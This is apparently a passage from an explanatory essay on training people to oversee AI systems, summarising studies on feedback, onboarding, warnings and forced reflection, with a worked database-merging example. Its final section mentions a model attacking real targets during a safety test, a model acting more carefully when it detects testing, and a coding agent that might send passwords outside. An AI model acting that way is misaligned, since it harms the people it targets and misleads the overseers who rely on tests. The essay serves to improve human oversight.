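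Instead, Grammarly, a program that checks writing, found more errors per word in the letters of the people who had learned how the assistant worked. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). If error rates follow a bell curve, a random letter from the taught group would have a higher error rate than a random letter from the other group about 68% of the time. The taught group also accepted more flawed suggestions per word.

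The two groups behaved alike in most other respects. They asked for suggestions, accepted them and edited them about equally often. Two of the researchers rated the groups' letters as equally relevant, clear and appropriate. The taught group rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared.

The researchers suggest, as one plausible reading, that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it more than they should have. This "overtrust" would fit the higher ratings for ease of use. The taught group also rated the suggestions as slightly more error-free, although that difference could be due to chance.

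### Other explanations for the extra errors

Something other than trust may explain the result. Most participants in both groups said in interviews that they had noticed the mistakes, and nobody described leaving one in on purpose. The researchers mention that the taught group may have been focusing on the content of suggestions instead of their spelling. Participants may also have reasonably decided that speed mattered more than polish in a practice letter.

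The length of the longer video could have affected the results, apart from what it taught. It lasted almost nine minutes, compared with four for the other, so the taught group may have been more tired or impatient when they began to write. They did worse on one very easy question, whether the assistant worked without AI, and the researchers suspect that the long video contributed to careless reading. A comparison video of the same length on an unrelated subject would have ruled this out.

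The group that saw the short video also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the group that saw the long one (10 of 24). Native language had no clear effect on how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but the researchers describe no such check for the total number of errors in the letters. That total includes mistakes people typed themselves, where native speakers would probably have an advantage.

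Chance could also explain the main study's result. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. Choosing at random would have given 40%, so both groups apparently avoided some errors, and the taught group avoided more. The researchers used this difference to set the size of the main study, where it reversed. A pilot of eight people is too small to contradict a study of 48, but the reversal is a reason to wait for a larger experiment before believing either result.

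The evidence is also stronger for the letters than for the suggestions. The researchers had planned to compare errors in the letters. They used a one-sided test even though the difference ran against their prediction, but the difference is large enough to be significant in a two-sided test also. The analysis of flawed suggestions was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the *share* of accepted suggestions that contained errors did not clearly differ between the groups.

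The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model, and the errors were artificial. Current models rarely misspell words, and their mistakes are more often ones a reader can't spot at a glance. Knowing how a system works might be more useful for finding those mistakes.

The taught group understood the assistant better, but there is no sign that this understanding helped them check its work. This counts against the idea that better understanding automatically leads to better checking. The experiment doesn't establish that teaching people how AI works makes them worse overseers, since the taught group's extra errors may have been a coincidence.

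Kieras and Bovair's account predicts this. Nothing in the long video would have helped anyone work out which of five suggestions contained a mistake. The video couldn't mention the step that inserted the mistakes, because that would have given away the experiment. The statement that software "filters" the suggestions might even have misled people. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily assume it also removed bad grammar.

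### AI literacy and common misconceptions

Courses in AI literacy usually teach what AI systems are in general and how to use them sensibly, so they are less closely tied to a particular overseer's decisions than the videos were. Two earlier results bear only indirectly on the value of these courses, because neither study included any teaching. In the experiment by He, Shorrer and Xia, frequent users of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than other people did. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists tended to read the charts more accurately. Familiarity and professional training seem to have different effects, but people who stay in machine learning for years may have been more careful to begin with.

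Lin offers material for a more focused course. His taxonomy lists six misconceptions about language models, says what is true in each, and supplies a question to expose the error. The misconceptions are that these models:

- are just autocomplete
- produce the average of the internet
- only repeat memorised text
- remember everything about a user, or nothing
- have a neutral core under a removable safety filter
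- think like humans, or understand nothing at all

For the misconception about memory, the question is where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, which is about connections, like the wiring diagram. An employee who asked it would learn whether Monday's instruction never to merge records with different birth dates will still reach the agent on Friday. The question about averages, also a practical one, is what happens when someone changes the prompt or the settings that control randomness. The employee could find out by running the same pair of records through a test copy several times.

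Other corrections have less to do with supervising an agent. Learning that "just autocomplete" understates what these systems can do might stop an employee from dismissing the agent's abilities, but it wouldn't tell them which merges to open. It could also leave them feeling well informed, which is the same danger as with the cover letters.

Lin proposes the taxonomy as a diagnostic tool and doesn't test it on learners. A test would have to check whether learners predict a system's behaviour better afterwards, for instance by asking them what the agent will do on Friday. Asking them only whether the six statements are true would not be enough.

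### Facts that could change what an overseer checks

A course designer can apply Kieras and Bovair's principle by asking of each fact what the employee would do differently after learning it. These are reasoned guesses about the database agent, not results from an experiment:

| Fact about the agent | What the employee could predict or do |
|---|---|
| It reads names, addresses and phone numbers, but not birth dates | Expect errors in families, and open merges where the birth dates differ |
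| Its instructions are not saved between sessions | Expect it to break Monday's rule on Tuesday, and put the rule in its saved settings |
| It can change live records without asking | Restrict its access before it starts, since a review may come too late |
| It may treat the same pair differently on another run | Avoid treating one good merge as proof that similar ones are safe |
| The vendor replaced the underlying model last night | Take a new sample, because the old one describes a different system |
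| It contains billions of numbers adjusted in training | Nothing specific |
| It produces text one word or word fragment at a time | Nothing specific, unless the course adds which errors this causes |
| Software filters its output | Nothing until the course says what the filter removes |

The facts near the bottom may satisfy curiosity or help someone follow a later explanation, and a developer repairing the agent would need far more of them. But an employee who learned only those facts could say more about the agent without knowing any better where it goes wrong.

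People may not remember even the useful facts when they need them. People who had learned that a lit indicator ruled out a fault in the main storage unit still switched to the other unit, and a listener who had repeatedly read what the recommender used still asked about the lyrics. The vendor could therefore put the most important fact on the screen as well as in the course. If the log showed each pair of records as the agent received them, with the birth dates in a separate column marked "not seen by the agent", the employee wouldn't have to remember that the agent never had the dates.

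## Whether prediction, feedback and practice correct overseers

A column marked "not seen by the agent" would give the employee one useful fact, but the company still wouldn't know whether the employee understood the agent accurately. It could test this by having the employee predict what the agent will do and then showing them what it did, which might also correct their understanding. In the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, the online participants became noticeably less sure of their understanding only after they saw their test results.

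Training can target people's confidence in a system, their knowledge of its errors, or their decision to check its work, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with the others. An employee who trusts the agent less may still not know which merges are wrong, and even someone who knows which merges to suspect may not open them.

### Feedback and confidence

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people's trust in a chatbot changes as they use it. Psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong answer with others. The researchers warned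 all the students in the instructions that the assistant might be wrong.

In one experiment with 420 students, half learned the right answer after each question and half didn't. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint from the assistant. Among those who had a conversation, these are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

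| | Assistant right the first four times | Assistant wrong the first four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to resist an assistant that had always been wrong. But when the assistant had always been right, feedback accurately taught students this and made them more likely to believe its first wrong answer (67%, compared with 38% without feedback).

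An earlier experiment, in which all 123 students got feedback, suggests why. The students were unsure about the fifth question, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time. It persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had adjusted how much they trusted the assistant in general, but they couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

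People can also notice that an assistant is unreliable without acting on it. In a version without feedback, 128 students rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right, but accepted its final answer about as often (89% compared with 90%). A questionnaire alone would have made these students look better prepared than they were.

The persuasion rates probably don't apply to ordinary use, because Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. The effect of feedback is better supported, since it appeared both when they compared separate experiments and when they assigned feedback at random.

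Longer practice with feedback doesn't always produce visible learning. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who each completed 30 tasks with an AI, involving grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

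This looks like a failure to learn, but it may not be. The researchers compared people's estimates with a standard rule for updating beliefs, which treats the old estimate as if it came from *S* earlier cases:

New estimate = (*S* × old estimate + successes) ÷ (*S* + successes + failures)

Suppose someone's estimate is 90% and *S* is 10. The estimate should rise to (9 + 1) ÷ 11, or 91%, after one success and fall to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, after one failure. A person who rounds to the nearest 5% would still correctly report 90% after the success. In the data, people were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged estimate could reflect rounding, a change too small to report, or a real failure to learn.

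### Lessons about where a system fails

Onboarding trains people before they start working with a system. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used it to teach people when to rely on an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. An algorithm used 25 people's earlier decisions to find ten groups of similar photographs in which people tended to rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then wrote a description of each group, which might cover, for example, uncongested highways at night.

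There was one lesson for each group. The learner judged a photograph, optionally using the AI's answer, and then found out whether they and the AI had been right. Next they saw a description of the group, more examples from it, and advice on whether to rely on the AI there. At the end they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers then tested people on 20 photographs, with 50 people in each condition. People averaged 78.5% accuracy alone, 77.2% with the AI's help, and 82.6% with the AI's help and the lessons. A simpler course gave feedback on examples without describing the groups. People who took it averaged 80.4%, which was not clearly better than having no lessons. This suggests the descriptions mattered, although the simpler course also used groups from a different algorithm.

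The same method did not help people working with a language model. People who answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 averaged 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People working alone scored 52.8%, and Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than they were that lessons could add little. GPT-3.5's explanations also often contained expressions of doubt, which already warned people to be careful.

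Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) that the measure was partly at fault. Someone who correctly expects the AI to get a question wrong may not know the answer either, so the lesson wouldn't improve their score. They therefore asked only whether people would use the AI for each question. Twenty people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends, judged a set of questions, studied the descriptions from the earlier experiment, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting where the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). No comparison group judged the questions twice without studying the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition.

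The lessons also made people worse on some subjects:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Each figure comes from very few questions, but the researchers found a plausible cause for the declines. People had applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't really fit. Similarly, an employee who learns that the agent confuses relatives might assume it won't confuse two unrelated men called J. Smith.

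A more accurate system may also have fewer error patterns worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if the system got at least a third of the answers within it wrong. In 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%, so a person who had learned it perfectly would still be unprepared for the other 89%. Both models are old, but the problem could well be worse with current models, whose errors are rarer.

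### Warnings beside each case

A company can also put the warning next to the case, so that nobody has to remember it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some of them had help from a simulated AI that did badly on two kinds of item in each task. Some workers saw a warning on those items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

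People who had the AI and the warnings identified reviews and birds more accurately than people without AI, but they weren't clearly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings. On satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate, neither form of help made a clear difference.

The warnings worked best where people could judge the answer themselves. Most people could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart without help, but did worse when the AI gave them a wrong answer. The warning prevented that. For fake reviews, it didn't improve accuracy on the doubtful items, probably because people who knew the AI was unreliable still couldn't tell whether a review was fake. The database employee could use a warning if the birth dates are on the screen, but not if the records contain nothing that separates the two men.

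Some people also needed practice before the warnings helped. On the reviews, an exploratory analysis found that people who saw warnings were at first no more accurate than those who had only the AI, but became more accurate than them over the 30 items.

### Tutorials built from a model

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people what a model had learned about fake hotel reviews, so that they could judge reviews themselves. Some of the 480 online workers read rules drawn from research, such as "fake reviews contain more superlatives". Others studied ten reviews in which software had highlighted the words that most influenced the model, and some did both. The word "Chicago", for example, counted as evidence that a review was fake, because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

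After any of the tutorials, people judged about 60% of new reviews correctly, while the model was right 86% of the time. People who had no tutorial did slightly worse, but the difference was clear for only two of the five tutorials. In a second experiment, another 480 people took the tutorial that combined rules with examples. Those who also saw coloured highlights on the new reviews judged about 70% correctly. Many people the researchers interviewed separately had memorised the highlighted words without understanding why they mattered.

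The workers' opinions were a poor guide to how well the tutorials worked. About 90% of those who got both rules and examples called the tutorial useful, a higher share than for any other version, but they weren't clearly more accurate than the other workers.

### The decision to check

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pause to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

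Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested a replacement but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three steps had similar effects, so the table combines them:

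| | Suggestion at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Making people think first protected them from some of the AI's errors but hardly changed their overall accuracy. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% if they had to think first. Thinking first apparently led them to reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

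This is some evidence for the objection that making people more doubtful also makes them reject good outputs. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the employee rejects a correct merge, a customer has two records for a while longer, but if they accept a wrong one, a son may receive his father's bills. In a job where both mistakes are equally harmful, forced reflection might only slow the work down.

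People also handled the AI's errors best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction might remove the step that helps. People who enjoy difficult thinking accounted for most of the gain in choosing both the ingredient and its replacement correctly.

Even someone who thinks carefully may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who has no bias or mistaken beliefs and simply weighs the costs. A simplified version of their calculation is:

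Gain from a check = chance of an error × chance of catching it × benefit of correcting it − cost of the check

Suppose 2% of merges are wrong, the employee would catch 90% of the errors they looked at, and each check takes 15 seconds, or 0.25 minutes. If correcting an error saves the employee ten minutes of dealing with a complaint, a check saves them 0.02 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.18 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes, so they are better off not checking. But if the same error would lose the company an hour of work, each check saves the company 1.08 minutes on average, more than four times as long as the check takes.

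In this example, an accurate mental model can reduce checking. An employee who believed that 5% of merges were wrong would gain 0.45 minutes from each check, so they would check. Training that corrected their belief to 2% would lead them to stop. The company would then have to change the employee's incentives or require the checks, because the employee's belief would already be correct. Huang and colleagues also show that small differences in ability can cause abrupt changes in behaviour. In the example, the employee gains from checking only when the error rate is above about 2.8%.

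### Whether the correction lasts

Researchers tested nearly all of these methods within a single session. Mozannar and colleagues tested people on new photographs, but straight after the lessons. Cabrera and colleagues left the warnings on the screen, and Buçinca and colleagues kept making people wait or choose first, so neither experiment shows what people would do without the help. Lai and colleagues removed the help in their first experiment, and little of the benefit remained.

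Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, note that most research treats people's mental models as fixed and that few studies follow how these models develop. They propose that performance feedback teaches people when to rely on an AI and when to rely on themselves, but they don't test this.

Older evidence suggests that some corrections last longer than others. People who had learned how Kieras and Bovair's control panel worked were still better at spotting shortcuts a week later. In Wilson's experiment, people who had lowered their ratings of their own understanding were overrating it again, at least partly, after a week. Knowledge of a particular fact about a system may outlast a general feeling of doubt, but nobody has compared the two directly in overseers of AI.

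### A prediction exercise with 20 cases

The database company could combine these methods in a short exercise. The employee receives 20 pairs of records, five of each of four kinds, chosen because the agent might get some of them wrong. For each pair, they write down what they think the agent will do and how sure they are. The company then runs the agent on a test copy of the database and shows them the results. The employee repeats the exercise with 20 new pairs a week later, and with another 20 after the vendor replaces the underlying model.

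The results might look like this. The figures are invented, and each cell gives the employee's prediction, their confidence and how many of the five they got right:

| Kind of pair | What the agent should do | First round | Second round | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical records | Merge | Merge, 95%: 5 right | Merge, 95%: 5 right | Merge, 95%: 5 right |
| Father and son with the same name and address | Keep apart | Keep apart, 80%: 1 right | Merge, 80%: 4 right | Merge, 80%: 1 right |
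| One customer at an old and a new address | Merge | Merge, 70%: 2 right | Keep apart, 60%: 3 right | Keep apart, 60%: 3 right |
| Two branches of one company | Keep apart | Keep apart, 80%: 5 right | Keep apart, 90%: 5 right | Keep apart, 90%: 1 right |
| All 20 pairs | | 81%: 13 right | 81%: 17 right | 81%: 10 right |

In the first round, the employee predicted that the agent would do the right thing every time. They saw from the results that the agent usually merges fathers with sons, and by the second round they expected this. Their average confidence was 81% in both rounds, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the improvement.

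After the update, the agent mostly stopped merging fathers with sons but started merging different branches of the same company. The employee was as confident as before but was right only half the time. Without the third round, they would have kept checking merges within families, where few errors remained, and ignored merges between branches. Cabrera and colleagues similarly propose that developers test each new version and send users updated descriptions of its behaviour.

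Five pairs of each kind are enough to reveal a large change like this one, but not a small one. The exercise also covers only the kinds of error someone thought to include.

### How a poor sample creates false assurance

If all 20 pairs had been identical records, the employee would have predicted 20 merges with 95% confidence and got every one right. The company might have concluded that the employee understood the agent very well, even though none of the cases was difficult to predict.

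A random sample would be fairer, but it could easily mislead too. If 20 of the agent's 1,000 merges are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a two-thirds chance of containing no errors. An employee who assumed that the agent is always right would then get a perfect score. When all 20 sampled merges are correct, the data are still compatible with an error rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

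This happened in the tutorials by Lai and colleagues. The model had classified all ten example reviews correctly because they came from its training data, on which it was more accurate. People could learn which words the model relied on, but not when those words would cause it to make mistakes.

A sample full of difficult cases can mislead people in the other direction. The agent handled seven of the 20 pairs (35%) wrongly in the first round, but only 2% of its merges in daily work are wrong. An employee who took 35% as the general rate might start rejecting correct merges. The company should tell employees how common each kind of pair is in the real database, and use a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

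### Where feedback is scarce

Training with feedback seems least available where oversight matters most. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult a language model about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice its errors. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and may depend on many other things, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer.

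This objection applies more to judging whether an output is right than to predicting what the output will be. A radiologist can find out at once whether a tool flags calcium deposits as bleeds by running it on scans that contain them, but may have to wait weeks to learn whether it missed a faint bleed in a new patient. The employee can see immediately that the agent merged two records for J. Smith, even if nobody discovers that the records belonged to different people until one of them complains. A prediction exercise can therefore teach people how a system tends to behave, even in fields where it takes a long time to find out whether its outputs were right.

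To teach people about errors, a company needs cases in which somebody knows the right answer. It can use old cases with known outcomes or plant errors. But old cases with a clear outcome may be easier than unresolved ones, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### When the system behaves differently in a test

An agent may behave differently in an exercise than at work, even if it isn't hiding anything, because a language model's output depends on the text it receives. Twenty tidy pairs in a test copy are a different input from the nine-hundredth pair in a long overnight job. In a more serious example of behaviour varying with the situation, Mythos 5 attacked real targets in the UK AISI test, although it recognised the harm when asked directly. A model might also respond to signs that it is being tested. If the agent were more careful in the exercise than at work, the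 employee would learn how it behaves in the exercise, not how it behaves at work, and would trust it more as a result.

The company can reduce this risk by drawing some cases from work the agent has already done. The morning after a run, ordinary software could select 20 pairs from a backup of the original records, including several that share a name and address but have different birth dates. Before opening the log, the employee would predict what the agent did with each pair. Since the agent had finished the job before the software chose the pairs, it couldn't have treated them as a test.

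This works only for actions that the agent has already taken and the company can still reverse. It would be a bad way to learn whether a coding agent sends passwords to an outside company. To learn that, the company would have to rely on a simulation, where the agent might behave differently, and keep the passwords out of the agent's reach in the meantime.
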